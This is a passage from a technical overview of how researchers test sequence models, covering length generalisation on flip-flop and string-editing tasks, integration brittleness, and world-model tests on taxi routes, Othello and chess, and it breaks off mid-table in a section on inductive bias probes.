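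The threshold for success matters for the same reason in *First Passage Attention* (2026), which compares six architectures, including an LSTM, on strings with 80% ignores. A model passed if its error was at most 1%, which would allow more than 3,500 wrong answers on the sparse set of Liu and colleagues. Four architectures passed in all fifteen training runs and two failed in all fifteen. The attention models had only one layer, so a failure may be due to the model's small size rather than its type of attention.

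*PaTH Attention* (2025) describes a new position encoding and proves that, for any maximum length n, some two-layer transformer using it solves the flip-flop task with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100. The proof doesn't show that training would find that transformer. The ordinary transformers in the 2023 study could also have solved the task in principle.

State space models are a newer family of recurrent models. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained very small versions of Mamba-2, a state space model, on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 100. The one-layer model answered every read correctly in 96% of the longer strings, and the two-layer model did so in 99%. So a recurrent design doesn't guarantee the perfect score that the LSTM achieved.

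Zhou then made the task harder by adding an instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. If a string writes 1, 0, and 1, then undoes once, the stored bit is 0. The model now has to remember earlier bits as well as the latest one. The two-layer model got 98.6% of ordinary strings right and 87.4% of the longer ones.

To separate the effect of undoing from the effect of length, Zhou also built strings of at most 50 symbols with eleven writes in a row, ten undos, a run of ignores and one read. The model got 41% of these right, while guessing would get 50%. Zhou concludes that the model had learned the shortcut of flipping the current bit at each undo instead of retrieving the earlier one.

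The evidence for this shortcut is incomplete. Changing a bit that the string had already cancelled should never affect the model's answer, but it did in 38% of the strings the model had got right, which shows a real fault in those cases. However, if the written bits are random, always flipping would be right half the time, so flipping alone can't explain a score of 41%. The model's accuracy clearly collapsed, and it did so at a length the model had trained on, so length can't be the cause.

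### Sequences that cannot occur

Flip-flop tests use rare but valid strings. An evaluator can also give a model a sequence that is impossible under the training distribution, but then there is no correct next symbol, and the evaluator can only describe what the model does. Bau and Andreas (2021) did this with small recurrent networks and transformers in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*. They generated random artificial languages, took a valid beginning and added a symbol that could not come next.

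A model might then predict from the last symbol alone, or treat it as a mistake and predict from the rest. The models' predictions were close to a weighted combination of these two predictions. The combination fitted best when the researchers raised each set of probabilities to a power and multiplied the results, which favours continuations that fit both. Models trained on text with randomly replaced words relied slightly more on the earlier context. These findings help describe how models behave after, for example, a typing error, but an evaluator would have to decide which behaviour is desirable before calling either a failure.

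### Separating length from content

Longer sequences usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. A long sentence tends to have more complicated grammar, and its words may depend on others further away. To test length alone, an evaluator keeps the same task and the same set of symbols and changes only the sequence length.

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained a separate transformer for each of six simple operations on strings of zeros and ones. They trained on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 symbols and tested on new strings of the same lengths, shorter strings and longer ones. This table gives the percentage of completely correct outputs.

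| Operation | 0–10 symbols | 11–15 symbols (as in training) | 16–20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a symbol at the start | 41.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the first symbol | 52.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse the string | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

The models failed on every longer string, even when they only had to copy it. The failures on short strings are just as informative, because long-range dependencies cannot explain them. There are only 63,488 binary strings of 11 to 15 symbols, and the models had trained on 44% of them, so the perfect scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look.

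A score of zero for exact copies doesn't show what went wrong, so in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) classified the errors. They trained small transformers to copy a string, to swap its two symbols (every a becomes b and vice versa) and to reverse it. The training strings had either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 symbols.

When the input was longer than that, copying and swapping failed mainly because the output stopped too early. Nearly everything before that point was correct. On shorter inputs, models trained on only one of these tasks usually got the whole string right, and when they failed, they often produced the correct string and then added extra symbols. These models had learned the operation, but also roughly how long an output should be.

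The researchers tested whether the symbol that marks the end of an output caused the models to cut answers short. They trained other models to pad every output to 70 symbols, so that the answer no longer ended where the output did. These models also cut the answer short and switched to padding at about the usual length.

For reversal, the beginning of the output was wrong too. This could mean that the models had not learned to reverse, but checking the beginning is unfair to this task. A model that reversed only the first 40 symbols of a longer string would produce the last 40 symbols of the correct answer, and the check would count that as completely wrong. The reversing model also had only one layer, while earlier theoretical work suggests that the task needs two.

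Variš and Bojar found the same dependence on length in translation from English to Czech. They grouped sentence pairs by the number of tokens in the Czech sentence and trained a separate model on each group. Each model did best on sentences of about the length it had trained on. The model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times the correct length when the correct translation had at most 10 tokens. The groups ranged from 31 million pairs for the shortest sentences to 0.4 million for the longest, which may explain why the models trained on long sentences were weaker overall, but not why their translations of short sentences were so long.

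A follow-up experiment separated the effect of length from that of grammar. The researchers joined short sentence pairs into examples of 51 to 60 tokens and trained models only on these. Models trained on two or three joined sentences did almost as well on long sentences as a model trained on real long sentences. They had never trained on a dependency that spanned a long sentence, so much of the usual drop in performance on long sentences must come from length alone. A model trained on about six very short sentences joined together did worse on sentences of more than 40 tokens, which suggests that long-range dependencies also matter.

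Some later tests increase the number of events a model has to track, which also makes the text longer. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) trains models on short texts about the contents of boxes with up to 6 changes, and tests them on texts with up to 26. A model that fails on the longer texts may be unable to handle their length or to combine so many changes. An evaluator could distinguish these two causes by adding irrelevant sentences to a text with 6 changes until it is as long as one with 26.

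### Integrals as a test of rules

In mathematics, an evaluator can check an answer without a reference solution. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) used this in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* to test a 2019 transformer trained to find integrals. The model took a formula as a sequence of symbols and produced its integral as another sequence. A computer algebra program differentiated the output and checked whether the result matched the original formula. On three ordinary test sets, at least one of the model's top ten answers was correct for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems.

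The researchers first changed only the numbers. The integral of k × x^42 is (k / 43) × x^43, so a model that has learned the rule should be right for every k. The model solved the problem for k = 26 but not for k = 53 or k = 88. Over many values of k from the range common in training, its first answer was wrong 45.5% of the time. Its fifty best answers always included a correct one.

They then added functions that the model could integrate separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the model had already produced all the parts of the answer. It integrated x^209 and x^764 separately but failed on their sum. For pairs of such powers of x, the first answer was wrong 85% of the time. For sums of ordinary problems, it was wrong 15% of the time with two terms, 44% with three and 79% with four. They used only short problems to keep the sums within the lengths the model had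 trained on.

They tested longer problems separately, by counting the operations in a formula. The training problems had up to 15.

| Operations in the problem | First answer wrong | All ten best answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| 25 | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 24.4% |
| 35 | 59.2% | 49.0% |

The errors increase gradually here, unlike in the string-editing tests, where accuracy fell to zero just beyond the training lengths. Length alone can't explain them, because the model often failed on sums of familiar length, and a formula with 35 operations usually has more parts to combine than one with 15.

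Welleck and colleagues tested whether the model failed because it ranked correct answers too low or because the search for likely answers missed them. In 91.6% of the cases where the first answer to an ordinary problem was wrong, the model gave a known correct answer a lower probability than its own wrong one. A better search would not have helped in these cases. Checking more answers can help. For simple exponential functions, the failure rate fell from about 30% with one answer to 3% with 500, but for sums of two powers, it was still 71% with 50 answers.

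They also wrote a program that changes formulas step by step in search of failures. It found that the model failed on the constant −104, whose integral is −104x, by giving an answer that simplified to −48x − 625. This kind of search is good at finding faults but doesn't measure how common they are, because it keeps only the problems the model gets wrong.

The model is old and was trained only on generated integrals, so these failure rates don't apply to current language models. The method still applies, because it needs only a rule that relates the answers to different problems and a program that checks those answers.

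### How position encodings affect length

The weighted average in attention doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so transformers usually need extra information about each symbol's position. This information is called a position encoding, and the choice of encoding affects how a transformer performs on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

- Learned absolute encodings give each position its own set of numbers. If no training string has more than 40 symbols, the numbers for position 41 never receive any training.
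- RoPE rotates the numbers that represent each symbol by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score then depends on the distance between two symbols.
- ALiBi lowers the score of each earlier symbol in proportion to its distance.
- NoPE uses no encoding at all. The model can still get some information about order, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

In their translation study, Variš and Bojar suggested that encodings based on distance might reduce the dependence on length. Later results on copying support this. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, an ordinary softmax transformer with a suitable encoding copied strings up to 64 times as long as those in training. The earlier failures one symbol beyond the training range therefore came from particular designs and training data, not from transformers in general.

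The best model on this copying task also multiplied its attention scores by the logarithm of the sequence length, which counters dilution. In the formula above, a larger T reduces the maximum weight on one position when s is fixed, but not necessarily when s grows with the logarithm of T.

### Predicting which tasks transfer to longer inputs

Researchers have also tried to predict from the task itself whether a transformer will handle longer inputs. The leading theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can easily check whether a string has more ones than zeros. Under an idealised account of training, the theory guarantees that a transformer without position encodings will transfer to longer inputs on any task a C-RASP program can solve. An extended version of the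 language covers absolute position encodings. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the theory has predicted experimental results well.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a direct test in which transformers were trained on many artificial languages with strings of up to 200 symbols, then tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for the languages that C-RASP can express and fell with length for the others. This pattern held across training runs. However, the longest test strings were only two and a half times as long as the longest training strings, while the guarantee covers any length.

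*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the theory to retrieving and copying symbols, so it also covers some of the tasks in this section. The theory guarantees transfer to longer inputs when the symbol to look for occurs only once, but when it occurs several times, the guarantee depends on the exact task. Flip-flop strings usually contain several writes, so they usually fall into the second case. The theory gives the same result for copying forwards and backwards. In Zavoral and colleagues' experiments, copying transferred to shorter strings and reversing didn't, but both failed on longer strings, which are the case the theory addresses.

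The guarantee is weak because it doesn't specify how much training is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) illustrates this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. C-RASP can express a family of variants of this task, so the theory predicts that transformers will transfer to longer inputs on all of them, which appears to contradict experience. The paper explains this by proposing that transfer might need an astronomically large number of training examples. It derives a bound on that number, although earlier work had shown that no general method can compute such bounds for every C-RASP task. A developer with a fixed training set therefore still has to test the model on longer inputs.

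### A limit for any fixed transformer

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on transformers with bounded position encodings that applies even with perfect training. For any such model and any small number ε, there is a fraction δ such that changing less than δ of the symbols in an input, other than the last one, changes each predicted probability by at most ε. The same δ works for inputs of any length.

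The theorem implies that no single transformer it covers can solve the flip-flop task at every length with a fixed margin of confidence. If one string starts with "w 0" and another with "w 1", and both continue with the same long series of ignores and end with a read, they differ in one symbol out of n but have opposite correct answers. As n grows, that symbol becomes a smaller fraction of the input, so the model's two predictions become almost identical and at least one of them can't be confidently right. This doesn't contradict the proofs that transformers can solve the task, because those proofs allow a different transformer for each maximum length. The theorem doesn't cover ALiBi, because ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as the distance increases.

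Pasten and colleagues tested the idea on a range of language models, from GPT-2 to recent ones. They gave each model 190 zeros, and 100 versions of the same sequence with some randomly chosen symbols changed. Every model still predicted a zero in all 100 cases with one symbol changed, and nearly all of them did with nine changed. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect.

These results agree with the theorem but don't reveal a fault, because zero is still the best prediction after 181 zeros and nine ones in random places. A better test would use a pattern in which the few ones affect the correct prediction, such as the researchers' example 1010010001..., where each gap between ones is one zero longer than the last. They prove that no transformer of the kind they study can eventually predict both this sequence and an endless series of zeros. The conflict appears slowly, since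 ones still make up almost 10% of the first 189 symbols and 1.4% of the first 10,000. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail, so an evaluator has to test up to the longest input expected in use.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A model can avoid some of these problems by writing down intermediate results. In the flip-flop task, it could write the stored bit after every instruction. To update the bit, it would then need only the latest instruction and the bit it had just written, so it wouldn't have to look far back in the sequence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this approach made models reliable on long artificial sequences, but they didn't test it themselves.

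They also point out that writing out the steps may not remove the problem, because a single step can still depend on a memory lookup inside the model. The model now relies on its own output too, and a wrong bit stays wrong until the next write. If each of 255 updates has a 0.1% chance of error, and no later write corrects a mistake, the final bit has about a 20% chance of being wrong. A test of written-out steps should check the steps as well as the final answer, because two errors can cancel out and leave the answer correct.

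## Forcing detours to test whether a model tracks its situation

In many sequences, the state, meaning the facts about the current situation, determines which steps can come next. In chess the state is the position on the board, and in a list of driving directions it is the car's location. A model that predicts well may track the state, or it may rely on patterns in the training data that usually lead to the same prediction. An evaluator can test which it does by forcing a legal but unusual step and checking whether the model's later predictions still fit the state.

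### Why valid next steps prove little

A common check is to count how often a model's most likely next step is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the game cumulative Connect-4 to illustrate how little this check can reveal about a model. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any of the board's seven columns that isn't full. They play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column.

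Suppose a model ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7. All its predictions are legal as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1,000 / 1,001)^7, or 99.3%. With the usual six rows, the share is (6/7)^7, or 34%. The model therefore looks almost perfect on the taller board and poor on the usual one, even though it has no information about either board.

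Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history, it also allows exactly the legal longer continuations. A model that is right 99% of the time has no such guarantee, because two states can allow the same next moves but different longer continuations. One pair of boards in the paper takes at least four moves to tell apart, and about 8.8 × 10^27 different 29-move continuations are legal on both.

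### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further ahead. Both rely on a 1950s theorem by Myhill and Nerode, which implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

A smaller version of the game shows how the tests work. It has two columns, L and R, with room for three disks each.

- **Compression:** two histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. LR and RL both leave one disk in each column. A model that allows LL after LR but not after RL makes a compression error.
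- **Distinction:** two histories that reach different states must differ in some continuation. After either L or R alone, both columns are still open, so the legal next moves are the same. But LLL is legal after R and illegal after L, because it would put a fourth disk in the left column.

In the second case, ten continuations of three to five moves are legal after R, but after L only their last move is illegal. If a model allows four of the ten after R and rejects them after L, its distinction recall is 0.4. If the model separates the two histories by five continuations and four of them are correct, its distinction precision is 0.8.

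An evaluator needs both tests. The model that ignores the board allows every continuation after every history, so it scores perfectly on the compression test but has zero distinction recall.

Trained models give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its steps a probability above 0.01. They can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they take a pair of histories, sample 30 continuations from the model after one, and check whether each is also allowed after the other. The pair fails if any of the 30 is not allowed.

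### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on driving directions. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end symbol. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state was the taxi's current intersection together with its destination, and the researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route:

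- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that took a random turn at every intersection.

The new tests gave very different results from the usual measures, on which all three models did very well. When the models always chose the most likely turn, 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations, identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

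| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn scores are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model separated different states almost without error, but it failed the compression test for half the states. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the first turn of each continuation, the model's compression score was 100%, so the disagreements appeared further along the route.

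These scores depend on the cutoff for counting a step as allowed. For the random-walk model, a cutoff of 0.1 gave a compression score of 0.16, and a cutoff of 0.0001 gave 0.79 with a distinction recall of 0.97. At a cutoff of 0.000001, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because almost every step counted as allowed. Vafa and colleagues correctly point out that no cutoff gave any model a perfect score on both tests, but the evaluator's choice of cutoff determines whether the random-walk model looks half right or mostly right. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object to the cutoff for this reason in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

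The shortest-path model's low scores are good evidence that it hasn't recovered the street map, but they don't show that it predicts shortest routes badly. Even an ideal predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because such turns never occur in its training data.

It is also hard to tell how much of the random-walk model's advantage over the shortest-path model comes from the type of route, because the random-walk model was much larger (1.5 billion parameters compared with 89 million) and trained on far more data. The noisy-path model is a better comparison because it was as large as the random-walk model and, counting repeated passes, processed more training data (8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion). It still scored much lower, so the random-walk model's advantage probably comes from the variety of its routes.

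### What happens after a detour

Vafa and colleagues had each model plan a route one turn at a time. At every turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn. A random detour used any legal turn, and an adversarial detour used the legal turn the model ranked least likely. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination within the length limit. This table shows the share of routes that were valid at each detour probability.

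| Detours | Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
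| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model handled detours even worse than its score in the 1% column suggests. Its test routes had about 39 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of them would contain no detour. The model completed 69% of its routes, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it must have failed on nearly every route with a detour. The noisy-path model's results fit the same pattern.

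In *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, an MIT news article about the study, Vafa describes this result as the effect of closing 1% of the streets, but the test in the paper replaced 1% of the turns and left the map unchanged. According to the article, the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were random.

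Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, using 6,400 generated routes between randomly chosen intersections. Their program followed real streets wherever it could and added a false street only where a route took an illegal turn. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets whose direction didn't match their label and streets that would have needed flyovers.

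As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated random slips can't explain the strange streets. However, the model could still have a correct map and sometimes mistrack its position. It would then produce turns that are legal at some other intersection, and its errors would cluster on the routes where it had the wrong position. The control doesn't rule this out because it spread errors at random.

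### Othello, chess and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello, and one passed. That model, trained on synthetic games, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every rate of detours up to 50%. The other, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal with 10% random detours. In the article from MIT, Vafa suggests that the models differ because random games include bad moves that champions never make.

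Chess experiments by Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cutoff altogether. An opponent plays White and makes only legal moves, and the model fails as soon as it replies with an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on different collections of games and with different training objectives, and they were able to force illegal moves from all of them. For a model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, the opponent's success rate depended strongly on how it chose its moves:

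- 17% with the legal move the model considered most likely.
- 52% with the legal move the model considered least likely, as in Vafa's adversarial detours.
- 67% with random legal moves.
- 97% with the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

So this model handled the adversarial detour better than random play, and the detour was far from the worst case. A model that scores well under such detours could still fail against an opponent who looks for its errors.

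The chess results also limit what we can conclude about random training data. Against random moves, a model trained on 16 million human games failed 11% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained on random games. One possible reason is that a model trained on human games plays better, so it beats a random opponent quickly and has fewer chances to make an illegal move. The two models also trained on different numbers of games.

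Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" allow only one arrangement, the same one allowed by "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text gives 40% as the upper limit. These scores are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones.

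### A map inside the random-walk model

Outputs alone aren't enough to tell whether a model has the wrong map or uses the right one badly, so later work has looked inside the models. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to neurons, measuring how much the sets of active neurons overlap when two inputs lead to the same state or to different ones.

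In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the taxi models themselves and disputed the original explanation. They focused on the large random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the space of activations for that intersection. They could then identify the taxi's location on new rides by finding the direction that best matched the current activations. The method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

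A model can contain information without using it. In most of their chess models, Balogh and Jelasity found that the board positions they could read from the activations had no causal role in the next move. Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited their model's internal signal for a taxi's location. They chose scenes in which the taxi was one turn from its destination, and replaced the signal for the current intersection with the signal for another that was also one turn away, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then output the turn that would have been right from the new location. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of scenes when the added signal was for a random intersection.

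Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model represents the streets between intersections. Given the activations and a proposed turn, a probe correctly identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases, at intersections it had not been fitted on. They could also read the exact set of legal turns from the signals of 99.4% of intersections. They call this map highly faithful, which is fair for the intersections and legal turns. The evidence for the streets is a little weaker, since the probe missed about one connection in nine. It is unclear how many of those misses reflect gaps in the map rather than limits of the probe.

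Beckmann and colleagues found that the model also relies on a signal for the direction of its destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%, even though at least 99.5% of turns were still legal.

### How the model loses its place

If the map is accurate, the illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues propose that the signals for different intersections interfere with one another. The model has about 4,500 of these signals but only 1,600 dimensions to store them in, and most of their variation lies in 244 of those, so the signals must overlap. On average, an intersection's signal has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with its closest neighbour's, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the two have the same direction.

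This is risky because a weaker signal lets a smaller amount of noise cause an error. If the true intersection has a signal strength of 400, a neighbour with an overlap of 0.67 registers as 268, so random noise has to close a gap of 132 before the wrong intersection appears stronger. If the true signal drops to 200, the gap is only 66.

Many such mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signals. A turn that is legal at the mistaken location is therefore often legal at the real one. The model also uses its record of recent locations, which helps it recover. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the location signals from earlier steps on rides of about 30 turns, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%.

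The true signal is weakest when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which was rare in training. Rides in the model's training distribution start a median of 9 turns from their destination, compared with 32 for the routes behind the reconstructed map. States with at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in rides like those used for the map. These states accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. The taxi model's failures thus resemble the flip-flop errors in the previous section, which also occurred on sequences that were possible but very rare in training.

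Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the adversarial detour test on 10,000 rides, with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn. The random-walk model reached its destination on 63.6% of rides, compared with 51% in the original test (standard error 5 percentage points). It made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%.

Single forced turns did not disturb the location signal more than the model's own turns. Repeated forced turns did harm because the least likely turn almost always leads away from the destination, leaving the taxi far from it late in the ride. This fits the original detour table, where the random-walk model completed 97% of routes with 50% random detours. It could not have done so if it lost track of its location at every forced turn.

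They explain the compression scores in a similar way. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection, and 94 of these pairs failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection, so the disagreement in the failed pairs arose later, during the continuation.

To check this, they kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to 4 turns away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 turns away, although the location at the end of the routes was correct in 419 of 420 cases. At the longest distances, 30 continuations of about 85 turns contain about 2,500 predictions, and one rejected step fails a pair (the section on counting failures covers how small error rates compound). A low compression score can therefore reflect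 the length of the continuations as well as a failure to recognise the same state.

A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in the training of a smaller model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.40 when only 1.8% of the model's rides stayed on the streets. The model made the same wrong predictions after both histories, which counts as agreement in the test.

### Repairing the location signal

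If weak and noisy location signals cause the illegal turns, fixing the signals should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise just before illegal turns on rides like those used for the map. This cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The repair also worked in the detour test, where random edits of equal size removed at most 9%.

In a broader experiment, they strengthened the signal of the true intersection after every turn.

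| Measure | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between random intersections with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed under adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is good evidence that the location signal matters in all three tests, but it explains some failures better than others. The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures in the first row but only about a quarter of those in the second. A more precise repair might prevent more. The remaining detour failures could also have other causes, such as stopping too early, so the experiment doesn't show that interference causes all of them.

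The repair isn't practical either, because the evaluator has to supply the taxi's true location at every step. A navigation system with that information could look up the legal turns on a map.

### The shortest-path models have no such map

The paper's measurements show that not all the taxi models contain an accurate map, although its title and main claims could suggest that they all do.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
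|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the location worked in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection identified correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
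| Rides completed under adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The two models trained on shortest paths learned a usable representation of direction but a poor one of individual intersections and streets. This fits their behaviour, since a model that heads towards its destination along familiar routes does well until a detour forces it off them.

Despite these measurements, the shortest-path models may still contain location information. In a separate experiment on the first of them, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. The original study also reported about 91% with a probe. But edits based on the probe changed the model's next turn as intended in only 20.5% of scenes. So the location can be read from the activations, but there is little evidence that the model uses it much.

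### What the two papers agree on

Both papers support the finding that the models are fragile. The models trained on shortest paths fail after a single detour, and the random-walk model fails on a large share of rides when detours are frequent and adversarial. Testing the models' next turns gave near-perfect results and didn't reveal these failures. None of the three models is suitable for someone who needs reliable routes under such conditions, whichever explanation is right.

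Researchers disagree about why the random-walk model fails. Vafa and colleagues concluded from its routes that its map is incoherent. The editing experiments by Beckmann and colleagues are strong evidence against this, because the model's turns changed as they would if its map were accurate. The original conclusion still stands for the models trained on shortest paths.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour, and say it has recovered the world model only if it allows exactly the legal continuations after every history. A model with a perfect map that sometimes loses track of its location fails by this definition. Beckmann and colleagues treat the map, the tracking of location and the choice of direction as separate abilities that can fail separately. In a later test, covered in the next section, Vafa and others instead examine what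 a model learns when it is retrained on a related task.

How to fix the model depends on the cause. If its map is wrong, it needs training data that covers the streets better, but if it loses track of its position on long rides far from the destination, it needs more rides of that kind. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides but did not train a model this way.

They did compare the large model with two narrower ones, also trained on random walks, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). One had ordinary training, while the other also learned to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. Teoh and colleagues argue that little in ordinary training makes a transformer condense the past into a compact state, because attention lets it look up any earlier symbol.

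Under adversarial detours, the narrower models completed 77.5% and 78.5% of rides, compared with 63.1% for the large one. The extra training objective made almost no difference to completion, although it improved identification of the next intersection from 81.9% to 94.8%. Both narrower models lost their place less often than the large model, on 0.56% and 0.24% of steps compared with 1.52%. They had also made six passes through the training data and the large model only one, so longer training may explain their greater reliability.

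## Refitting a model to a new task under the same laws

The detour tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. But developers often fine-tune, or refit, a pretrained model by training it further on a small dataset for a new task. For example, a developer could refit a model that predicts the positions of planets to predict the force on each planet. The same laws of motion govern both tasks, so a model that has learned those laws should need only a few examples of the force.

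In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues turn this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so every learning method has an inductive bias, a preference for some ways of filling the gaps over others.

### How the probe works

1. The evaluator chooses a set of states, such as the possible boards in Othello, and works out which state each sequence leads to.
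2. They generate many small datasets in which the label of a sequence depends only on its state. If the number of states is finite, they give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
3. They refit a fresh copy of the pretrained model to each dataset.
4. Each copy predicts the labels of further sequences, and the evaluator compares its predictions for pairs of sequences.

The probe has two scores when the number of states is finite. R-IB, for respecting state, is the probability that two sequences in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, for distinguishing state, is the probability that two sequences in different states get different predictions.

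Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay (S). The walks R and RS both end at position 2, and RR and RRS both end at position 3. An evaluator refits four copies of a model on other walks, one copy for each way of labelling the two positions, and gets these predictions:

| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | R | RS | RR | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
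| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

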